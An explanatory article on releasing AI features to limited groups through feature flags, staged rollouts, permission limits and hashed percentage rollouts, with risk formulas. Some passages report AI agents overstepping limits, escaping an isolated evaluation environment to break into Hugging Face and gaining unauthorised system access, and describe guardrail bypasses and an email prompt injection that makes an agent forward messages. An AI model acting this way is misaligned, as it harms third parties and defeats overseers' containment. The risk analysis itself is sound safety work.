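# Limiting new AI features to employees, volunteers, subscribers or regions to contain risk

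## What it means to limit an AI feature to certain users

Companies that build AI assistants often release a new feature to a chosen group of people before they offer it to everyone. For example, a company might build an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) that reads a user's inbox, drafts replies and sends them. For the first month, the company lets only accounts on its own email domain turn it on. If the agent sends a confidential attachment to the wrong address during that time, the attachment comes from an employee's mailbox, and the engineers can hear about the mistake the same day. Outsiders may still receive the agent's emails, but none of them has given it access to a mailbox.

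A feature's access group is the people or organisations allowed to use it at a given stage. In the example, the group is the company's employees. Their use of the agent is internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, before or apart from release to customers. Four other groups are common.

| Access group | A rule that selects it | How someone gets in |
| --- | --- | --- |
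| Employees | Email address ends in the company's domain | The company hires them |
| Preview volunteers | Account carries a "beta" mark | They ask, and accept that the feature is unfinished (an opt-in preview) |
| Subscription tier | Plan equals a given paid tier | They pay |
| Vetted organisations | Organisation is on an approved list | The provider first checks who they are and what the use is for (vetted access) |
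| Countries | Country equals, or does not equal, a given one | They are there |

*Segments*, a documentation page from the web-hosting company Vercel, has nearly the same rules for four of the five groups. It has no rule for vetted organisations, probably because someone has to vet an organisation before software can check its status.

A feature flag is a setting, read while the software runs, that turns a feature on or off for particular users. Adobe's *Introduction to Experience Rollouts* describes features that are already in the live product but hidden from customers until someone switches them on, which requires no new installation. A targeting rule is a condition on a user's attributes, such as email domain, plan or country, that determines what the flag returns. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for managing flags, gives the example of a rule that returns "Available" for any email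 address ending in ".edu". A flag can have several rules, and their order matters when a user matches two of them. A staged rollout widens access in steps, with a decision before each one, so the term doesn't cover a rollout where the percentage of users with access rises on a timer.

### What the limit applies to

Google expanded access to Gemini Spark, an agent that works in Gmail, Docs and other services, through several of these groups. According to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026), Spark went first to "trusted testers" and, as a beta, to US subscribers of AI Ultra, the company's top plan. According to the log in Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Google began opening Spark on June 17 wherever its Gemini apps run, except in ten countries and regions. On July 14 it reduced the exceptions to the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United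 Kingdom, and two days later it added the cheaper Pro plan in the United States. Infobae's *Google amplía el acceso a su agente de IA Gemini Tasks* (2026) reports that later in the year Google renamed the agent Gemini Tasks and made it free in 190 countries and territories, with the same four exceptions. Users still had to be adults with a personal account, not a work or school one.

Spark may also have had an employee-only stage. Bathgate's *Google is building its own OpenClaw alternative* cites a Business Insider report that Google was testing an agent named Remy in a staff-only version of the Gemini app. It is unclear whether Remy became Spark.

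Limiting who can use an agent is different from limiting its permissions, which are what it can read, change or send. Users of Google's Spark agent choose which apps it connects to, and Google designed it to ask before it spends money or sends an email. Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* announced that Spark was opening to Pro subscribers in more than 160 additional countries, while a new permission, browsing with the user's saved passwords and logged-in accounts, was starting only in the United States. On July 14, by contrast, Google expanded both access and permissions at once by adding countries and letting Spark edit shared documents. If complaints had risen that week, either change could have been the cause.

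A developer can also choose what to restrict. It can restrict a whole model, the trained system that a product runs on, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it offered GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers. It can restrict one feature and leave the rest of the product open, as Google did when it announced Spark for testers and US Ultra subscribers while giving everyone in the same app its new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Or it can restrict a version with fewer safeguards, the refusals and filters that block dangerous requests. The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Anthropic built Fable for the general public and lifted some safeguards for Mythos.

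That last kind of limit depends on the safeguards on the public version. Someone who bypasses Fable's filters gets part of what Mythos users have, without appearing on any list. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*, Anthropic believes the order came after officials learned that users could bypass Fable's guardrails.

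### Why containing harm and learning from use pull apart

One safety reason to release an AI feature to a small group first is to contain the harm it might do. Fewer users means fewer failures, and the company can reach the people affected. If an AI agent misbehaves, a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version, disrupts a few hundred people instead of millions.

The other reason to limit access is to learn from real use what testing missed. Developers test models before release, and some use deployment simulation, in which they give a new model the openings of past user conversations and measure its replies. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness), and developers can't write tests for uses they haven't thought of. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners, it wrote that "no evaluation can represent every product configuration,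 multi-step attack, or real-world workflow."

Careful users whom the company knows are best for containing the email agent's risks, because they read each draft before it goes out, keep the agent away from anything sensitive and report an odd reply within the hour. But the company learns most from typical users, who approve drafts without reading them, keep family quarrels, old newsletters and scams in one inbox, and stop using a product that annoys them without saying why.

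Suppose 500 employees each have the agent send 20 emails a day for 20 working days, and it makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 emails. The trial produces 200,000 emails and 20 serious mistakes, which the company can clean up by hand. If a million members of the public then each have the agent send 20 emails a day, the same error rate would produce 2,000 serious mistakes daily. But if the public's messier inboxes and lighter checking raise the rate to one in 1,000, there would be 20,000 a day, ten times as many as the company predicted from the trial, where employees' care had kept the error rate low.

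This is selection bias, error caused by observing people who differ from those the conclusion is about. The usual remedy is a representative sample, one whose users and tasks match those of the whole population. For the email agent, a representative sample would have to include some careless strangers, whom the limit was meant to exclude.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, acknowledges that staged release may not reveal every use and proposes that a neutral third party, perhaps a "staged release board", choose who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and a board would help with this. It could also bring in a wider range of users than the developer would pick, but it would still have to decide how much risk to accept to include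 typical users.

### From staff trials to staged models

Software companies were limiting new features to certain users long before AI assistants. They have staff use unfinished products at work, which is called dogfooding (Android Authority uses the word for Google's trial of Remy). They also make canary releases, named after the birds miners used to detect gas, in which a small share of users gets the new version first. Adobe recommends a sequence that combines the two. A developer tries the feature in their own session, then a defined preview audience gets it, and then the share of users rises from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100%. A randomly chosen 1% resembles the full user base much more closely than staff do, and that includes having careless users. Containing the risk then depends on keeping the group small and being able to turn the feature off quickly.

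The best-known early staged release in AI was organized by model size rather than by user. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the schedule: a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to its ability) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Spreading the release over nine months was meant to allow time to study the risks of smaller versions before larger ones came out, and to give other researchers and the public time to adapt.

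During the staged release, OpenAI also shared the model with four institutions: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. They studied it under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. This arrangement is close to what providers now offer as vetted access. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI described combining staged release with sharing among partners as a likely foundation of responsible publication.

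It is hard to tell how much the staged release of GPT-2 achieved. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and they acknowledge that they could not expect to see what state-backed groups were doing. We would expect to see no harm if the staging worked, but also if GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The technology site The Decoder adds that the feared harms failed to appear probably in part because alternatives were already available. It also dates the staged release from May, as a revision of OpenAI's original position, whereas Solaiman and colleagues count the February version as the first stage. If The Decoder's dating is right, GPT-2 is a weaker example of a plan made in advance than people usually assume.

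*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. The developer also chooses whether to gate access, admitting only selected people. Gating a hosted system lets the developer revoke access later, though people can get around the gate by sharing screens and passwords. Gating a downloadable system is much less reliable. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to release the weights (the file of parameters that makes up the model) later, but they leaked 12 days after hosting began. Solaiman also objects that gating leaves the power to make critical decisions with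 the developer.

A later paper, *Beyond Release* (2025), distinguishes release from access, because a system can be available to people who lack the money, skills or equipment to use it. The distinction matters for subscription tiers, where a feature may be open to anyone in principle but reach only those who can pay.

Nearly all ways of limiting users depend on the developer running the system on its own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download and keep. Staged access before an open release is therefore valuable, yet Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the documentation of the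 16 widely used or frequently misused models they surveyed. They warn that developers may have used staged access without mentioning it, and this was the case for Stable Diffusion, one of the 16.

Companies sharply changed how they release hosted models in 2026. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT, launching a model generally meant opening it to anyone, but that the most capable models now go first to users the company trusts, and perhaps to everyone else later. Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cybersecurity workers. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview within Project Glasswing, a programme for a small number of organisations.

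Glasswing's partners were chosen because they could repair software before attackers had the same tool, not because they were typical users or only because they were careful. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models such a release as a game between a laboratory, attackers and defenders, cites a report that Mozilla used its early access to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. In the model, the best head start for defenders is about 168 days, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. These figures depend on the paper's calibration. The finding that some head start is better than none is more robust, holding in 80% to 95% of runs with varied assumptions for every model transition tested.

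### Other reasons for a limited launch

A company might restrict a feature in the same way without any safety concern. One reason is limited computing capacity, and Adobe lists managing server load among the uses of a gradual rollout. Another is to sell subscriptions. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) treats Spark as the selling point of Google's paid tiers, and a feature can only sell subscriptions if the free plan lacks it. Xataka points to rivalry as a third reason. OpenAI had just broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and limiting access to a short list of users makes that kind of copying harder.

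Laws and government pressure can also determine who gets a feature. Apple is withholding its rebuilt Siri from the European Union and blames rules that would give rival assistants the same system access. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 customers because the Trump administration asked it to and approved the names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold and objected to this kind of government process as a long-term default, but in the same announcement it cited uncertainty about unforeseen risks as a reason for a phased release. A single launch can therefore have both a political and a safety motive, and the customer list alone does not show which applied.

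A company may also restrict a model for publicity, because calling it too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. The critic Gary Marcus argues in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic manipulated the press this way, and that OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-2. Anthropic, he says, added some guardrails and then sold the supposedly dangerous model to anyone who would pay. The later sale is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the version with fewer safeguards stayed restricted. Mozilla's repairs also suggest that the early access had some use. But he is right that a restriction alone doesn't prove a model is dangerous.

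Google has not said why it is keeping Spark out of the European Economic Area, as The Next Web notes, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company is worried about failures, regulators or competitors. Google's public log lists when each group got access, but not what Google measured beforehand or what result would have made it wait.

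## Deciding which harms a user limit can contain

Before a company picks an access group, it has to decide which harm the group should contain, because limiting users works well against some harms and hardly at all against others. A rough formula for the harm a feature does in a day helps to separate them:

expected harm = users × tasks per user × chance of failure per task × loss per failure

Expected harm is an average over many similar days. A chat assistant might have 1,000,000 users who each give it 8 tasks a day. If one task in 10,000 fails and each failure wastes $5 worth of someone's time, the expected harm is $4,000 a day. If the company limits access to 1,000 users, the expected harm falls to $4 a day.

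The total falls a thousandfold only if the other three terms stay the same. They roughly do in a canary release to randomly chosen users. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, describes how engineers can compare that group with everyone else. In a talk reported by New Relic, the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič explained that a larger trial group represents the population better but also increases the damage from a bad release.

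Employees are not a random sample of users, and they often use a different version of the product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that AI companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Staff may also let the system change experimental code or start training runs, and they use it for higher-stakes work. Suppose the 1,000 users are employees who each give the system 40 tasks a day, one task in 1,000 fails, and each failure causes an average loss of $500. Expected harm is now $20,000 a day, five times the figure for a million members of the public.

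Researchers who estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks use similar formulas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares harm with and without AI, and its general equation allows for changes in the volume of attacks, their chance of success and the harm per success. A company planning a trial should likewise multiply all these factors for each group of users, because a smaller number of attackers tells it little about the total risk if the other factors have changed.

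### Counting actions as well as people

Ten employees who each run an agent for 8 hours at 100 actions an hour produce 8,000 actions, about as many as the messages 2,200 ChatGPT users send in a day. This estimate uses figures from United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which reports that over 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT in mid-2025 and sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 3.6 each.

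The two sets of 8,000 also differ in what they can do. A chat reply has no effect until somebody reads and acts on it, while an agent's action may change code, send mail or reach an outside system before anyone has checked it.

Most such actions can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls (an agent's requests to use a program, such as a file editor or a mail service) from customer traffic. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human who approves actions. At that rate, 8,000 actions a day from ten people would still include 64 irreversible ones. The rate for a company's own staff could be higher or lower, because the sample covers customers and about half of it is software engineering.

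People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In the same research, people who had used Anthropic's coding agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users did interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. But interrupting helps only while a task is still running, as in a long coding job, and not after an email has been sent. Employees who work with an agent all day will soon be experienced users, so a company shouldn't assume that they will still be reading every draft in the second month.

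An AI deployment limited to employees can still be very large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. If each agent took 100 actions an hour around the clock, together they would take 72 million actions a day, the same number as 9 million people each sending 8 chat messages.

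### Five kinds of harm

The table compares five kinds of harm across the access groups from the previous section. "Any small group" includes a paid tier or a country if few people in it use the feature.

| Harm | Groups that reduce it | Groups that do little | What the total grows with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad answers to the user | Any small group, especially employees | A large paid tier or country | People relying on the answers |
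| Emotional or slow-building harm | Any small group, while it stays small | A large paid tier or country | People exposed, and for how long |
| Deliberate misuse | Vetted organisations; employees, apart from insiders | Preview volunteers, paid tiers, countries | Malicious users and what the system lets them do |
| Attacks on the user's agent through web pages or mail | Any small group, by offering fewer targets | Vetted organisations, if the aim is to keep attackers out | Targets, and what each agent can reach |
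| Unwanted actions by the agent against third parties | None reliably | All five | Agents running, and what they can reach |

A wrong answer mostly hurts the person who asked, so the formula holds here, and limiting the feature to any small group reduces the harm. Employees are the best choice because they know the product's weak points and can get a correction quickly. A paid tier helps only if it is small, since paying doesn't make anyone better at spotting an error. The harm can still spread when a user passes the answer on. For example, an employee who pastes faulty code from the assistant into the live product exposes every customer to the fault, even though only one person used the feature.

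Emotional harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or a delusion it encourages over several weeks, is harder to judge from a trial. Keeping the group small protects everyone outside it, but the company may not see any of this harm within the group. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that self-expression makes up a relatively small share of use. Suppose 2% of users confide in an assistant and 1% of those come to harm. Among a million users, that is 200 people, but a trial of 1,000 typical users has about an 82% chance of including none. A trial of the same size among staff who use the assistant for work is probably even less likely to include one.

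The formula also fits this harm badly because there may be no fixed chance of failure per task. The effect of the hundredth conversation can depend on the previous ninety-nine. Murray and colleagues similarly do not claim that their method applies to diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A month without complaints is therefore weak evidence for widening access to a companion-like feature, however many tasks the trial included.

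For deliberate misuse, who the users are matters more than how many there are. If ten people in a million want to use a feature for fraud, a random group of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. An opt-in preview with 1,000 places could include all ten, because they can volunteer. They can also pay for a subscription, and a country rule excludes only those who appear to be outside the permitted countries. Vetted access limits misuse better because a fraudster would have to get past the provider's checks.

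Limiting a feature to employees keeps outsiders from using it but doesn't prevent misuse by insiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists misuse by people inside the laboratories as a concern about internal systems. Kwon and Casper add that an employee with the right permissions could redirect such a system towards harmful goals, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. Far fewer people could cause harm this way than if the public had access, but each of them may have a model that doesn't refuse requests.

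Attackers without an account can also reach an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an email that tells an agent to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. Limiting access to a smaller group leaves fewer inboxes to attack, but vetting the members does not stop attackers from emailing them. Vetting may even select more valuable targets, since a thief can gain more from a bank's mailbox than from a student's.

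Anthropic notes that a successful prompt injection can do more damage when the agent has more tools, and that the stakes differ between an agent on a laptop inside a company network and the same agent on a personal phone. Moving a trial from the public to employees reduces the number of targets but may increase the loss from each one. The trial may also make the feature look safer than it is, because few attackers will write an injection for an agent that only 1,000 people use.

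The last kind of harm needs no malicious person. An agent may delete a stranger's file or enter a system that nobody told it to enter because doing so helps it finish its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model able to work for a long time has more opportunities for unwanted actions, and reports that limited staff use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. Choosing users more carefully does little to prevent this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards in an outside evaluator's environment, which a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. Anthropic had chosen to give that evaluator access,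 and the evaluator did not intend to attack anyone.

### An incident with no customers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release. No customer was using the model, so if "users" means customers, the first term of the formula was zero and the expected harm should have been zero.

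Counting agents instead of customers only partly fixes the formula. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. They were supposed to work separately, but they shared what they found, so one agent's discovery made others more likely to cross the same line. Harm can then grow faster than the number of agents. An average also hides a rare event of this size. A feature that causes a thousand $5 losses every day has the same expected harm as one that causes a single $5 million loss every thousand days, but the $5 million loss has only about a 3% chance of occurring during a 30-day trial.

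Restricting the model to internal use gave outsiders no chance to misuse it, and OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. But the agents were running with reduced safeguards, which is common in such tests because the developer wants to measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". This is the company's own judgement, made after the event. If it is right, OpenAI's customers, who were the least exposed to the model, had a protection that Hugging Face lacked.

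The incident happened in a hacking test, so it may be weak evidence about ordinary use by staff, and it doesn't give a failure rate for an email agent. Anthropic describes cyber evaluations as unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence and ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. But the incident shows that a system with no customers can seriously harm a third party, and the problem isn't confined to one company. Pistillo and colleagues write that the first real-world cases of "bounded" loss of control, meaning serious but containable ones, all originated in internal deployment. That description is too narrow if it is meant to cover Anthropic's three incidents, which took place at an outside evaluator, though those didn't come from ordinary customer use either.

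### Limiting users and limiting permissions

Limiting users is appropriate for harms that grow with the number of users, while harms that grow with what the agent can reach should be contained by limiting its permissions. Most agents need both. For the email agent, a small access group limits how many people get bad drafts, but the risk of a prompt injection leaking a confidential attachment depends more on whether the agent is allowed to open attachments and send mail outside the company.

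In the staff trial that cost $20,000 a day, halving the number of employees would reduce the expected harm to $10,000 a day. Removing the agent's ability to change live systems would reduce it to $200 a day with every employee still in the trial, if that ability causes the $500 losses and removing it brings the average loss back to $5.

A subscription plan is a poor substitute for this kind of limit. FeatBit, which sells feature-flag software, warns in its guide *AI Targeting by Segment, Region, Tier, and Risk Level* that a free account can still create a high risk if its agent can take external action. The guide recommends keeping commercial tier separate from risk level, and requiring stronger controls for actions that are hard to reverse or involve sensitive data.

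In Anthropic's apps, users can allow, block or require approval for each action. For example, they can let Claude read a calendar but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. Blocking an action is therefore safer than requiring approval when a mistake would be disastrous.

Permission limits reduce what the company learns. If the email agent can only write drafts, the trial will show how often it picks the wrong recipient, but not how often users would have let the mistake go out. The company therefore has to widen permissions in steps as well, preferably at different times from the access group, so that it can tell which change caused a new problem. Google made this harder for itself when it added countries and shared editing to Spark on the same day.

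It also has to find out what its agents can reach, which may be more than anyone intended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators check whether agents' permissions and credentials exceed what their tasks require, and test whether agents can obtain computing power they weren't granted. The paper acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to open such sensitive infrastructure to third parties. Internal reviews can also have gaps. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that the incidents it reported in July happened there.

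Even well-chosen permissions may not hold against a capable agent. OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though the company had meant to keep them off it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. The company paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training.

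## Setting up the access rule and the off switch

Once a company has chosen its limits, it has to write them as rules that its software applies to every request. Suppose Dana, who works for the company that built the email agent, asks it to answer her mail. The company's server identifies her from her sign-in and collects the attributes the rules need: her organisation, whether she has verified her email address, her plan, her country and whether she has agreed to join the trial. It tests the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that matches. If none matches, it returns a default, which should be "off" for a risky feature.

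OpenFeature's *Evaluation Context*, part of a vendor-neutral specification for flag software, covers how programs pass these attributes to a flag. Code can add them at several points, and later values overwrite earlier ones. If the server looks up Dana's plan in the billing records, but a later step copies a plan from her browser's request, the browser's value replaces the true one. Anyone who can edit a request could then claim to be a paying subscriber.

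### A rule list for the email agent

Exclusions come first, so that nobody can avoid them by qualifying for a group further down.

| Order | Condition | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The account is suspended, or the staff directory lists its owner as a former employee | Off |
| 2 | The organisation's administrator has blocked the agent | Off |
| 3 | The country is not on the launch list | Off |
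| 4 | The user's consent to the trial is anything other than "yes" | Off |
| 5 | The organisation is the company itself, and the staff directory lists the user as a current employee | On |
| 6 | The organisation is on the approved list | On |
| 7 | The user is on the preview list and has a verified email address | On |
| 8 | The plan is the top paid tier, and the organisation falls within the first 1% | On |
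| Default | No rule matches | Off |

The country rule blocks a top-tier subscriber outside the launch countries, even if her organisation is in the first 1%. If the subscriber rule came before the country rule, she would have the agent.

The country exclusion works only if the server knows the user's country. Under Cloudflare's *Targeting rules*, a condition on a missing attribute does not match, so if her country is missing, the software would skip the exclusion and might then admit her because of her plan. The server should therefore set any attribute it can't establish to "unknown". An "unknown" country isn't on the launch list, so the exclusion then applies.

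Some products also allow exceptions that take effect before the list. According to LaunchDarkly's *Manage rules*, settings for individually named users apply before the general rules, and developers can't change that order. An engineer who adds a colleague by name would exempt him from the country rule without noticing. LaunchDarkly checks prerequisites (other flags that this one depends on) even earlier, so the company should put any exclusion that allows no exceptions in a prerequisite flag. Feature Flag Service's *Targeting Rules* describes a product whose rules can only turn a feature on, so developers who use it have to write exclusions into the application itself.

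### Admitting a percentage

The subscriber rule admits 1% of organisations, and the software has to pick the same 1% each time without keeping a list. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. For a rollout by user, the calculation is:

rollout number = hash(flag name + user ID) mod 10,000

"Mod 10,000" means the remainder after dividing by 10,000, so the result is between 0 and 9,999. At 1% the software admits users whose number is below 100, and at 5% it admits those below 500. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* describes nearly the same method, but with a unique string for each rule instead of the flag's name. LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* uses 100,000 numbers, which allows finer steps.

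Suppose Dana's number is 62. She gets the agent at 1% because her number is below 100, and she keeps it at 5% because it is also below 500. Everyone else in the first group keeps it too. If the software instead drew a new 5% at random, about 95% of the first group would lose the agent, including most of the users who had learned its faults.

The group stays the same only if the inputs stay the same. Statsig keeps the same users if a developer changes the percentage on an existing rule, but a new rule has a new string, so it admits a different set of users. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* warns that lowering and then raising the traffic on a live rule may also reassign people. Including the flag's name in the inputs gives each feature its own 1% of users. Without it, the users with the lowest numbers would be the first to try every risky feature.

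A missing user ID causes different problems in different products. According to Unleash's *Stickiness*, its software falls back to the session ID and then to a random number, so a person with neither ID may have the agent on one request and lose it on the next. Statsig hashes a blank ID like any other, so it admits or refuses everyone without an ID together. In LaunchDarkly, if a rollout is set up by user but receives a device instead, the device gets the first option whose share is above zero, which may be "on".

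For the email agent, the company should hash the organisation's ID instead of the user's. Colleagues answer each other's mail and share mailboxes, so one person's agent affects people who never turned it on. If 1% of users get the agent, a firm of 200 people has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. That chance falls to 1% if the company rolls the agent out to 1% of organisations instead. LaunchDarkly's *Experiment traffic assignment* explains that everyone in an organisation then gets the same version. A subscriber who belongs to no organisation can count as an organisation of one.

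Assigning by organisation makes a rollout uneven because organisations differ in size. A 1% rollout might include a firm with 20,000 staff, or none with more than 50. LaunchDarkly's *Progressive rollouts* recommends assigning by user or session rather than by account, because the steps are then more stable. For an agent that writes to colleagues, keeping whole firms in or out is worth some unevenness, and the company can leave the largest firms until later. Some products don't offer the choice. In Adobe's *Experience Rollouts modes*, for example, targeting by organisation has no percentage rollout.

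### Separate flags for the model, tools and permissions

Separate flags for the model, each tool and each level of permission let the company give a group the agent without its riskiest actions. With a single flag, the company could only give the group the whole agent or none of it.

| Flag | Employees | Vetted organisations | Volunteers and subscribers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the agent | On | On | On |
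| Model | New version | Earlier version | Earlier version |
| Read attachments | On | On | Off |
| Write drafts | On | On | On |
| Send after the user approves | On | On | Off |
| Send without approval | Off | Off | Off |

If the agent starts attaching the wrong files, the company can turn off attachments and leave drafting on. It can also switch employees back to the earlier model without taking the agent away from them.

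FeatBit's *What Targeting Dimensions Should AI Features Use?* proposes similar levels, from no tools, through reading and drafting, to writing with approval. Its example puts the model and the permission level into one flag that returns a whole policy. This makes a mismatched combination less likely, but changing one setting means editing the whole policy. With separate flags, two percentage rollouts will choose different organisations because the flag names differ. If the same organisations should get both the new model and the ability to send, the developer can define the group once and use it in both flags, as LaunchDarkly recommends.

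These flags control only the company's own software. The mailbox provider applies its own limits through a token, the credential that lets the agent into the mailbox. Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained* points out that the provider rejects any request the token doesn't cover, so an agent with a read-only token can't send mail even if its code makes the request.

A token's permissions don't always match the levels of access a company wants. Google has one Gmail permission that covers both managing drafts and sending, and none for drafts alone, so an agent meant only to draft holds a token that can also send. Microsoft separates the two. *Microsoft Graph API Access is denied. Check credentials and try again*, on dcblog.dev, describes an error in which an app could read mail but not send it. For Gmail, the company should keep the token in a separate service that checks the flags before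 each request, and the model should have no direct access to the token. Instructions telling the model not to send mail are not enough, because a prompt injection may override them.

### Faults that admit the wrong people

Mistakes in access rules can go unnoticed for a long time, because people who get a feature by accident have little reason to complain. One of the simplest mistakes is to check only how an email address ends. A rule that accepts any address ending in "acme.com" also admits people at "notacme.com". Feature Flag Service matches domains by their ending, and its examples avoid this problem by including the @ sign. The mistake shows up as unfamiliar domains among the people the employee rule has admitted.

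An email address at the right domain proves little if nobody has verified it. Microsoft's *Migrate away from using email claims for user identification or authorization* explains that some users of its sign-in system can have any address in their email field, so someone from one organisation could pass as a member of another. Since June 2023, Microsoft has by default removed unverified addresses from the sign-in data it sends to new apps that serve several organisations, but some older apps still receive them. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), which tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft still tells developers never to use this field to decide access. An "employee" whose organisation ID isn't the employer's is a sign of this fault.

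Verifying email addresses doesn't keep out former staff. In December 2023, Truffle Security's *Google OAuth is broken sort of* reported that employees could open a separate Google account under a variant of their work address, such as one with a plus sign and an extra word before the @. Mail to the variant reaches their work inbox, so they can confirm the address. After they leave, the employer can't see or close the account, which still carries the company's domain. Google had not prevented this at the time. It tells developers to identify an organisation's members by a separate field called "hd", which these accounts lack, rather than by their email domain. Most of the services Truffle Security tested used the email address anyway.

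Contractors are harder to separate from employees because they may have genuine accounts inside the company's organisation, and only the staff directory can show that they are not employees. If the employee rule admits more people than the company employs, contractors or former staff are a likely cause. Adobe's *Audience in feature flags and feature groups* describes a calculator that estimates how many users a rule covers before it takes effect, which is a good time to compare the number with the payroll. The calculator gives no estimate for rules that depend on values known only while the software runs.

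A correct rule can also run on outdated data. According to Datadog's *Evaluation Context*, an app on a user's device keeps the same attributes until its code updates them, whereas a server builds a new set for each request. If a phone app stays open for days, someone who has cancelled a subscription may still count as a subscriber, and someone who has crossed a border may still be listed in their previous country. In the first case, the flag's log will show a different plan from the billing records.

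Lists of named users go out of date too. In *The User Experience (UX) of Feature Flag Targeting*, Nadel recommends readable entries such as email addresses because an administrator can quickly see who no longer belongs, though he concedes that addresses change. Addresses are also unreliable proof of identity, so it would be better for rules to match permanent IDs and for the control panel to show a name beside each one.

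If only the browser checks the flag, the rule hides the agent's button, but a user can still send the request that the button would have sent. *Validating only allowed domains with Google as IdP*, a forum post, quotes Google's warning that people can modify requests from their own devices. FeatBit recommends checking high-risk AI flags on the server. If only the browser checks them, the server's log contains agent requests with no flag check before them.

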